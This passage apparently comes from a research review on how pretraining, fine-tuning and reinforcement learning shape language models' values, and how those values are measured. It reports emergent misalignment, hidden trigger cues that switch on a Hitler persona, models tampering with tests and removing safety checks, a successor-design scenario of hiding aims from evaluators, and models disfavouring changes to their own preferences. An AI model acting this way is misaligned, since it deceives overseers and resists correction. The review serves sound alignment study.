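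The researchers then asked each model to act as an AI and choose between two options. In one question, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it serve the model's own aims while hiding this from evaluators. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option in 45% of such questions, compared with 9% for the model also trained on text about well-behaved AI. Filtering out most text about AI lowered the rate only to 31%.

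All the models then went through the same post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. They were trained to imitate about two million example conversations and to learn from pairs of better and worse answers. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary earlier training still chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained earlier on text about good AI.

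This looks like the persistence in the maze experiments, and the cause may be similar. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned dangerous or toxic requests from users, while the questions tested deception and the pursuit of power. Later training may not have changed the models' earlier tendencies because it rarely involved them, just as training on red rings never involved a cross. Tice and colleagues also trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and the rates hardly changed. They had some reason to expect a larger change, because a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues had found that language models tend to revert towards their original behaviour under further training.

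The effect of the documents about badly behaved AI depended on when they were added. When Tice and colleagues added them only near the end of pretraining, the model chose the bad option on about 46% of questions asked without a special instruction, compared with 35% for a model trained without them. When they spread the documents throughout pretraining, the rate was 27%. Brown and Young's formula wouldn't predict this. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that learns about bad behaviour early may represent it more clearly, which would make the behaviour easier to suppress in post-training.

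Timing mattered less for the good examples, which had a lasting influence even when they came late. Adding 500 million tokens of them at the very end of pretraining gave a rate of 15% after post-training, compared with 13% when about ten times as many were spread throughout.

These numbers call for caution because the researchers trained each model only once, gave it two written options instead of a real task, and used no reinforcement learning of the kind that rewards a model for solving problems. They also based the documents on the scenarios in the test questions. This overlap can't fully explain the improvement, since the good documents also reduced the rate from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents. But a model that picks the good option may only have learned what people expect an AI assistant to choose. The good documents also did not protect the models from later fine-tuning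 on harmful advice, which made every version misbehave much more widely.

### Later stages that overwrite or preserve values

Later training can quickly change the values a language model expresses when the training data relate to those values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through post-training. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion, and had another model classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

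The biggest changes came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. When one Llama model imitated WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its average probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the stage. When the same model instead imitated Alpaca, a set of machine-written answers to instructions, it became more supportive of immigration. About 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. People mostly use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so a developer could easily change a model's stance on immigration without meaning to.

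The next stage, preference training, teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. It hardly changed the models' stances, which Bhatia and colleagues attributed largely to the standard datasets, where the better and worse answers differ in length or tone but usually take the same side. When the researchers used pairs that took opposite sides, the result depended on the training method. Direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model towards the preferred answers without a separate reward model, strongly amplified stances the model already favoured but moved it only partway towards stances it didn't. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) left stances almost unchanged because developers add a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. Weakening that penalty allowed larger changes. So a value can survive a training stage because the data contain little that opposes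 it, or because the training method limits how far the model can change.

Something similar seems to happen in much larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that went through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but none of the later stages. These versions scored much like the released ones on safety evaluations. The researchers had not expected this, and warn against assuming it holds for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

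Deleting the supervised fine-tuning examples that display a bad habit works surprisingly poorly as a way to remove it, according to Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*. The team investigated traits such as expressing negative emotions and getting confused about dates. The failures suggest that visibly bad examples aren't the only source of such traits, and the team considers seven possible explanations.

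### Differences that appear only later

What a model learns early in training doesn't always last. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) trained models of up to a billion parameters on one kind of text and then another. Some of them lost much of what they had learned from the first kind when the later data included none of it. The models were small, and the experiments measured how well they predicted text, not what they valued. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that values learned early in training will always persist.

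Early training can also leave effects that tests at the time don't detect. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), language models learned from web text, then from material about music, and then from instructions. For some models, the first stage also included a little of the music material. The two groups performed about equally well after the second stage, but after the third, the models with early exposure had often kept their musical skill much better.

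The order of training also leaves a detectable trace in a model's activations. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned models on six datasets in turn, then trained a simple classifier on their activations. In one Llama model, the classifier could tell material in the first dataset from material in the last about 85% of the time. When the researchers mixed all six datasets from the start, the classifier did no better than chance. The trace indicates when the model learned something, but doesn't show whether the model values what it learned first.

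*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that differed in the last portion of their pretraining data. After supervised fine-tuning, the models matched in capability, instruction following and how often they refused requests, but the same further training then changed them in different ways. A developer who tested only those three things between these stages would have had no warning of the difference.

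## How fine-tuning changes what language models value

Before fine-tuning, a language model can write in the voice of almost any character, so it has no single set of values. Fine-tuning makes it write mostly as one character. Training on a few thousand examples of one kind of bad behaviour can change how that character behaves in areas the examples don't cover.

### From many characters to one assistant

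What people write depends on what they want and believe, so a program that predicts text well has to model wants and beliefs. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic describe a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. A model can't continue the story plausibly without keeping track of what each character wants. Marks and colleagues call the characters a model can simulate in this way personas.

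A developer can get a rough assistant from such a model without further training. She gives it the start of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, perhaps preceded by a dozen or so sample conversations, and the model continues with what the assistant would probably write. Post-training makes this character the default. Developers reinforce answers that people judge helpful and accurate, and discourage harmful ones. They may also write down the principles they want the character to follow, as Anthropic did in its constitution for Claude. Marks and colleagues describe this constitution as partly an attempt to create a new type of AI character for post-training to bring out.

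Character training shapes a model's personality directly. *An Introduction to Character Training*, from the RLHF Book, quotes Anthropic's account of Claude 3, the company's first model to have character training as an explicit part of fine-tuning. Anthropic wanted to give Claude traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness, and its researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

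The assistant seems to be built from characters the model already had. Anthropic's *assistant axis* maps a "persona space" in the internal activity of several open-weight models. Assistant-like behaviour correlated with a particular pattern of activity. When the researchers pushed activity away from this pattern, the models seemed to stop identifying as AI assistants. Emotional conversations could also shift activity away from it. According to Marks and colleagues, the same pattern exists before post-training, when it appears to represent helpful human characters.

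Fine-tuned models can also still take on unwanted characters. In one test, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued by writing that the goal was to make paperclips. Its training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but the goal is common in stories about dangerous AI.

When a language model plans in writing, the character it is playing largely determines which predicted outcomes it rates as good or bad. Training that changes the character can therefore change these ratings in many kinds of situations at once.

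### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't warn of them. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026.

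Several of the same researchers later revisited these experiments in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

Betley and colleagues ran two controls. The first paired the same requests with secure code, and training on it didn't cause broad misalignment. The second kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version also behaved well in the original tests, so the insecure code alone can't explain the misalignment.

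In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on bad advice causes broad misalignment as effectively as training on bad code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer in any field, but not after training on the correct ones. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

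Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in the fine-tuning data. Bad health advice caused some misalignment when it made up 25% of the mixture, but insecure code had to make up 75%.

In these experiments the model imitated complete answers that another model had written under instructions to be wrong, so it might have absorbed that model's misbehaviour from thousands of detailed examples. To test this, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before answering, for inaccurate advice or insecure code. O3-mini also became misaligned outside the training task, and it sometimes mentioned in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" or another character with no rules.

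Naturally occurring human mistakes have less consistent effects. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on human-written documents did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, although training on question-and-answer pairs derived from the same content did. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted answers caused some. Fine-tuning may partly undo a model's earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain.

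That can't be the main cause in OpenAI's experiments, because training on correct advice did no such damage. Wang and colleagues also repeated the imitation experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, and bad advice affected it about as strongly.

### Harmless facts and exploited rewards

The training examples don't have to be harmful in themselves. In a 2025 paper on "weird generalisation", Betley and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as one naming Wagner as a favourite composer. No answer mentioned Hitler's name or crimes. They mixed these with 3,000 ordinary examples and added a distinctive instruction about the reply's format to the 90 questions.

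After training on this mixture, GPT-4.1 normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When a question included the special formatting instruction, it acted like Hitler and became broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training. With the instruction, their model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions.

In another such experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then wrote as if it lived in the nineteenth century, and stated that the United States had 38 states. Neither the training nor the resulting behavior was malicious, so emergent misalignment looks like one case of a wider tendency to infer a whole character or period from a few details.

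Learning to exploit a reward can have a similar effect. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied models that had learned to exploit the scoring of programming tasks in a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline. Dubiński and colleagues recount that misalignment spread beyond the exploits. MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models safety training from human feedback, mostly on chat-like prompts. This eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

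OpenAI's results were milder. Wang and colleagues examined a model in the o3-mini family whose grader didn't detect when the model tampered with the tests for its code. By the end of training, the model cheated on about 80% of tasks, while a copy trained with a stricter grader hardly ever did. Both copies scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the copy that cheated was more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that interfered with its objective. GPT-4o changed in the same ways after imitating 6,000 examples of cheating.

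These new habits resemble cheating on tests much more than praising Nazis resembles writing insecure code. The two companies used different models, training and evaluations, so it is hard to tell why one found a wider spread of misbehaviour than the other. OpenAI's results do show that a model can score zero on a test for villainous answers even when training has changed what it is willing to do in less dramatic ways.

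### Inferring a character or learning a general rule

Marks and colleagues explain these results by proposing that training the assistant on a response to a prompt makes it more like the sort of character who would give that response.

Suppose a model initially gives a 98% probability to its assistant being careful and honest, 1% to its being malicious, and 1% to its being incompetent. The careful assistant would write insecure code unasked 1% of the time, and each of the others would do so 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one insecure answer cuts the probability of the careful assistant to about 50%, and a second cuts it to about 2%, with the rest split equally between the other two. If the user had asked for insecure code and all three assistants were equally likely to supply it, the answers would not have changed the probabilities.

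This explains the control with legitimate requests. It also explains the bird names, because someone who uses them probably lives in an earlier era. Actual fine-tuning changes a model in small steps and needs far more than two examples. Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat the whole process as Bayesian updating, partly because post-training also creates some internal features that the original model lacks.

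A rival explanation is that training produces the general solution because it is easier to learn than the narrow one. Soligo and colleagues argued this in 2026, using measures of each solution's efficiency and stability.

A toy model shows why training data on one topic might not prevent harmful answers from spreading to others. Suppose a model's tendency to give a harmful answer starts at −4, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 2%. Two weights, both starting at 0, can change this tendency. A general weight *g* adds to it on every question, and a medical weight *m* adds to it only on medical questions. If training on harmful medical advice raises the tendency on medical questions to +4, or 98%, the two weights must rise by a total of 8. If they rise equally, *g* is 4, so the tendency on every other topic is −4 + 4 = 0 and the model gives harmful answers there half the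 time. The narrow solution, with *g* = 0 and *m* = 8, fits the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which solution the model learns.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice while raising and lowering the size of the training steps. They found no meaningful example of a model that learned the bad advice just as well but behaved better elsewhere. This fits the claim that the narrow solution is hard to reach, although varying the step size is only one way to search for it.

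The two explanations are compatible. Pretraining text has plenty of characters who do harm wherever they can, and few who give ruinous financial advice but are decent about everything else. A model that had learned to simulate the characters in this text would easily learn general misbehaviour. The persona account explains more, since it also predicts that training on the same answer will have different effects when the request changes what the answer means.

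This may also explain why it matters whether a model knows its answers are wrong. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) proposes that training models against their own beliefs can induce misalignment, building on an earlier finding that training on maths problems with invalid solutions made a model more inclined to evil. A person who gives a wrong answer may just be bad at maths, but one who knows it is wrong is lying.

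### Measurements inside the models

Wang and colleagues looked for the change inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared the activity of about 2.1 million features before and after training on bad data and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They strengthened these features in the original model and weakened them in the misaligned ones to find the ten that most strongly controlled misbehaviour.

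"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" describes a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o, which responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Of the features tested, it had the strongest effect on misalignment. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in versions that fine-tuning had made misaligned. The change in the feature's activity after fine-tuning also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the training datasets examined.

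Several other features concerned sarcasm. Different training data activated different mixtures of features, so bad data do not all produce the same villainous character. Obviously wrong advice, for example, strengthened a feature for sarcasm in fiction and produced more absurd answers.

Experiments on open-weight models give similar results. Vetter and colleagues studied four of them and raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62% by strengthening a single feature. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in the model's activity that four unrelated kinds of bad data had in common and that existed before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout training reduced the rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as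 much as 45.4%.

These interventions are good evidence that fine-tuning uses a representation the model had already formed in pretraining. They don't establish whether it represents a character or a more general tendency to do harm, which is where the two explanations differ.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) also challenges the idea of a single consistent character. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. A defender of the persona account could reply that the second group is playing a hypocritical character, but if the account can explain either result after the fact, neither result is strong evidence for it.

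*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether emergent misalignment is robust. Its experiments reproduced the effect, but small changes in the training data altered the results considerably, and the internal measurements gave only limited evidence of a stable change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that measured rates can shift a lot when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The difference between a model and its own control is therefore more reliable than the percentages themselves, especially when readers compare papers.

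### Remedies and what they leave behind

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. When they instead used the same amount of correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, 0.5% were.

*An Emergent Mirage* also found an apparently immediate recovery, but traced most of it to differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. How fast a model recovers may therefore depend on superficial properties of the data as well as on the model's values.

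Inoculation prompting instead tries to prevent the problem by permitting the unwanted behaviour in the training instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, inoculation prevented 75% to 90% of the misalignment that came from exploiting rewards. Anthropic has since begun using it in training Claude.

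Dubiński and colleagues tested whether remedies like these remove the misalignment or only confine it to certain contexts. In one experiment, they trained models on recipes that contained poison if and only if the dish included seafood. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

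The toy model with two weights suggests how this can happen. Harmless answers on other topics push the general weight *g* back towards 0, but they don't affect *m*. Training can then fit all the data only by making the harmful tendency depend on the topic. In the real models, though, the cue still triggered a broad range of bad behaviour, including harmful advice and deception on subjects unrelated to fish.

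Other remedies left the same kind of residue, in very different amounts.

| Remedy | Model and measure | Without a cue | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% good conversations | GPT-4o, misaligned answers | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Train on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code | GPT-4o, misaligned answers | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Have users ask for the insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers | Near 0% | 7.1% |
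| Add an inoculation prompt to the Hitler examples | GPT-4.1, gives its name as Hitler | At most 1% in seven of ten models | Nearly 100% |

For the first two remedies, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The third row qualifies the result from Betley and colleagues' original control, which had looked harmless because nobody had tested it with prompts that resembled its training data. GPT-4o showed this effect at a rate of only 0.3%.

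The inoculated models also responded to cues that developers would struggle to anticipate. They had been trained with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Some called themselves Hitler when told to be funny while roleplaying, and even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The training instruction triggered the Hitler persona more reliably than the original formatting cue did in models without inoculation.

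The remedies are still worth using. They often eliminated misalignment in ordinary conversations, and training on good conversations afterwards left very little of it anywhere. The experiments were also small and used imitation, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers and reasons before giving them. Learning from its own answers and training on reasoning both seem to help. In a test that trained models to answer trivia questions falsely, the inoculation prompt later triggered misalignment in 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers when the model had learned from another model's responses, and 11.6% when it had learned from its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on full reasoning as well as answers reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

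A developer who doesn't know which training examples were bad probably won't guess the cues that reveal their effects. Internal measurements might give some warning. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test.

### Whether a good character would last

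Marks and colleagues argue that a character is a promising basis for good values. A model that can simulate people can already pursue goals flexibly, so it should be easier for training to adapt this ability than to build a new source of goals. Developers also mostly reward answers that a helpful, knowledgeable person could have given. If the character governs the model's behaviour, dangerous behaviour should have familiar causes, such as ambition or resentment, and researchers can use examples from ordinary text to look for signs of these causes inside the model.

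The account also implies specific advice for developers. If an assistant must keep its instructions secret, it is better to train it to say that it can't disclose them than to train it to claim that it doesn't know them, which would reinforce a character who lies. Training on stories about admirable AI systems should also help, as it did in Tice and colleagues' experiments on early training.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen good traits as well as bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a model trained with 5% of its reinforcement learning data rewarding beneficial traits. It scored 0.607 on a test of such traits, compared with 0.406 for a model trained the same amount on standard data alone. The paper also reports broader improvements on independently constructed evaluations. However, the main test resembled the training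 data. The other 95% of the training was also the same for both models, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if that portion strongly rewarded different traits.

Flawed rewards are one reason to doubt that a good character would survive heavy reinforcement learning. They favour motivations that lead the model to exploit the flaws, and the persona account itself implies that every reward for cheating makes the assistant more like someone who cheats. The character might remain human-like while its values got worse.

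Training might also produce goals that belong to no character. AlphaZero started from random parameters and learned to pursue victory without any human games, so its goal can't have come from a simulated person. Language models have had modest post-training compared with their pretraining, and many developers think post-training mainly brings out abilities the models already have. The evidence for this is mixed, since language models have struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in post-training, but small ones seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles almost from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training will give non-human goals more opportunity to develop, especially in settings unlike anything people write about, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings.

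A model could pursue a goal that none of its characters hold, starting with something as simple as a mechanism for switching between them. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a character who lies about the Games. Or it might usually play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob really doesn't know and Alice never answers the question, so neither character is dishonest, but the system still deceives the user. Similarly, a model could switch characters to keep users talking even if none of the characters wanted their attention, and examining each character's values would not reveal that goal.

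Some evidence suggests that post-training affects more than the text a model writes as the assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task that Claude likes and one that it strongly dislikes. When the model continued the message, the coin gave the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result only 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model it was trained from gave the two results about equal probability. The experiment can't show whether the network acquired preferences of its own or the assistant's traits affected its simulation of the user.

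Marks and colleagues say that personas did not seem to become a worse guide to AI behaviour during 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year. This is the impression of people who work closely with one company's models. A firmer test would be to check at intervals during a long course of reinforcement learning whether the persona features from a model's pretraining still controlled its choices.

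## How the outcomes a system values are measured

Researchers have to infer a language model's ranking of outcomes from indirect evidence. They can ask the model to choose between described outcomes, watch what it does in longer tasks, or examine its internal activity. These methods sometimes produce conflicting results for the same model.

### Choices between described outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested whether a model's choices fit a single ranking. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and global poverty falling by 10%. They showed these in pairs to 23 language models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Each model usually answered a question ten times, with the two outcomes in both orders. There are 124,750 possible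 pairs, so an algorithm picked the most informative, mainly those that seemed closely matched and involved outcomes it had rarely compared.

They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model's answers vary, the utility of an outcome *x* is a bell curve with a mean μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)])

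where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If a horse has a mean of 1.0, a kayak has a mean of 0.4, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the horse about 73% of the time.

Some sets of choices don't fit a formula like this. Suppose a model usually prefers a horse to a kayak, a kayak to a parrot, and a parrot to a horse. The horse's mean would have to be higher than the kayak's, the kayak's higher than the parrot's, and the parrot's higher than the horse's. This is impossible, so any fitted utility will fail to match at least one of the three choices.

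More capable models produced cycles like this less often. A model that settled each pair by a single coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Larger models gave more decisive answers that depended less on the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a sign of completeness, meaning that the model has a preference between any two outcomes. The fitted utilities also predicted new choices better in larger models.

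The utilities had some structure beyond a ranking. Compared with smaller models, larger models rated a gamble closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by probability. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time.

Coherence shows that a model applies some consistent standard when it answers, but not that it uses the standard for anything else. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked models to rank charities and other organisations alphabetically as a control. The models did this almost perfectly, which is not evidence that they value organisations more if their names come earlier in the alphabet. A model can also answer coherently on behalf of someone else. When Mazeika and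 colleagues told a Llama model to answer as various American politicians, the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most contested results concern how many of one thing a model would trade for another. Mazeika and colleagues measured utilities for different numbers of lives saved in different groups and fitted a curve to each group:

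U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

When quantities of two different things have the same utility, they give an exchange rate between those things. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christian lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model might deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly.

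The choices behind the ratio of ten may have been less extreme than it suggests. If two groups have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate is e^(*d*/*a*), where *d* is the difference between their values of *b*. Suppose *d* is 0.5 and every variance is 1, so the model chooses the favoured group about 64% of the time when both groups have the same number of people. With a slope of 1, the exchange rate is about 1.6. With a slope of 0.22, it is nearly 10. The model with the lower slope has the same mild preference between groups but responds much less to the number of people. An exchange rate therefore combines the bias between groups with the model's insensitivity to the number of people, and separating them requires the underlying curves.

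Other results attracted attention because they resembled older worries about AI. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially the strongest preferences. More reassuringly, they also tended to give low ratings to outcomes that gave AI systems coercive power. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

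In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four sets of outcomes (religions, animals, countries and policies) and found the same basic pattern. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and set. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post that describes an experiment of the same design, reports that the disturbing rankings also recurred. Models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims well above Christians. Most of the rankings were sensible, however. For example, the models preferred saving more lives to fewer, and elephants to cockroaches.

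### Wording, order and the option not to choose

A ranking of outcomes would mean little if small changes in how the questions are written could alter it. Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels, and also placed the questions after long software logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the model's utilities remained highly correlated across these changes.

The order of the options had more effect. When a model had no clear preference, it often chose the same letter whichever outcome was listed first. GPT-4o tended to pick A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as an expression of indifference. They averaged the two orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the fit improved considerably. A mere habit of picking one letter could produce the same improvement, because averaging would cancel it out. But the habit mattered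 mainly where the preference was weak, so both explanations imply that the model had little preference in those cases.

Meaningful changes in context can affect choices much more. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt presented the purchase as a pleasure rather than a practical need. The models' preferences may still be consistent, since people also buy better chocolate as a treat. But a ranking measured without context may not predict a choice made in a specific context.

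Numerical judgments seem to be a harder test of consistency than rankings. If someone would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, they should accept $20 to swap the first for the second. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that a single utility function couldn't reproduce language models' answers to such questions. But the models were estimating another person's preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence about the models' own.

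A forced choice also hides the difference between a firm preference and an arbitrary answer. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in moral dilemmas. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they chose one of those answers for 48% to 100% of the abstract questions.

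Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions made the remaining answers more informative. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between its stated values and its forced choices in the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But when models could also answer the dilemmas neutrally, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers from the rankings, so few choices were left to compare. The low correlation therefore shows that many models have no strict ranking of these values that holds across situations, not that they act against their stated values.

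This criticism applies only partly to Utility Engineering, where a model without a preference can still split its choices 50–50. But "depends" can also mean that the description leaves out information needed to make the choice. A model might prefer that a parcel arrive intact rather than promptly if it contains a vase, and the reverse if it contains medicine. Forcing the model to choose between "intact" and "prompt" without saying what the parcel contains would measure what it assumes about the contents.

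A model's refusals can also show what it values. Slama and colleagues asked five models which of two organisations a user should donate to, and all five refused more often when the pair included organisations they ranked low. Three of the models also varied their reasons, citing donation as a personal decision in 51% to 61% of refusals involving the organisations they liked least and 96% to 99% of those involving the organisations they liked most. Researchers often avoid refusals by starting the model's answer for it or asking again, as Slama and colleagues did in their main tests. Discarding the refusals would remove some of the best evidence about what the model ranks lowest.

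### Longer answers

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in reply to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the patterns in its decisions in concrete situations. Both are measured from written answers, but they can indicate different values for the same model.

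*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, ACL 2026) tested models on 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. For short answers, the model picked one of two actions, each associated with a set of values. Nair and Wang then estimated the weight of each value with an algorithm designed to rate individual players from the results of team games. For long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments with its most important values first, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared.

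The two measures correlated only weakly, and training the models as assistants improved the match only modestly. Rankings from lists of 5 arguments also poorly matched rankings from longer lists.

The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The two measures also differ in more than length, since a value might appear early in a list because it makes a good opening argument, yet have little influence on the decision. Noise probably lowers the correlation too, as one of the five models gave quite different rankings when it wrote its long answers again. The study is still a good reason not to assume that a multiple-choice test predicts what a model will emphasise in an essay. Similarly, the models in the Deep Value Benchmark often failed to infer other people's values from choices.

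### Actions in tasks

In Slama and colleagues' experiment, the models' donation advice closely followed their measured preferences. Each model's preference ranking of 72 organisations correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the ranking implied by its advice. The models weren't told to act on their preferences, and a user who asked for advice wouldn't have known about them. But asking which organisation to donate to is very similar to asking which one the model prefers, so this is a fairly easy test.

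The same preferences had little effect on how well the models performed. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular organisation. Two models did slightly better for organisations they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no clear difference. Even the model with the strongest effect improved only from 88.9% to 89.5% correct. On tasks that required web searches, programming or computer security skills, the researchers found no significant effect, although they tested too few cases to rule out a small one.

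Zhou and Ackerman tested incentives more directly. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. In the main comparison, both prompts said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged the work without seeing the prompts. Further comparisons changed other parts of the prompt.

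| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first prompt's work won, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high | Winning funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
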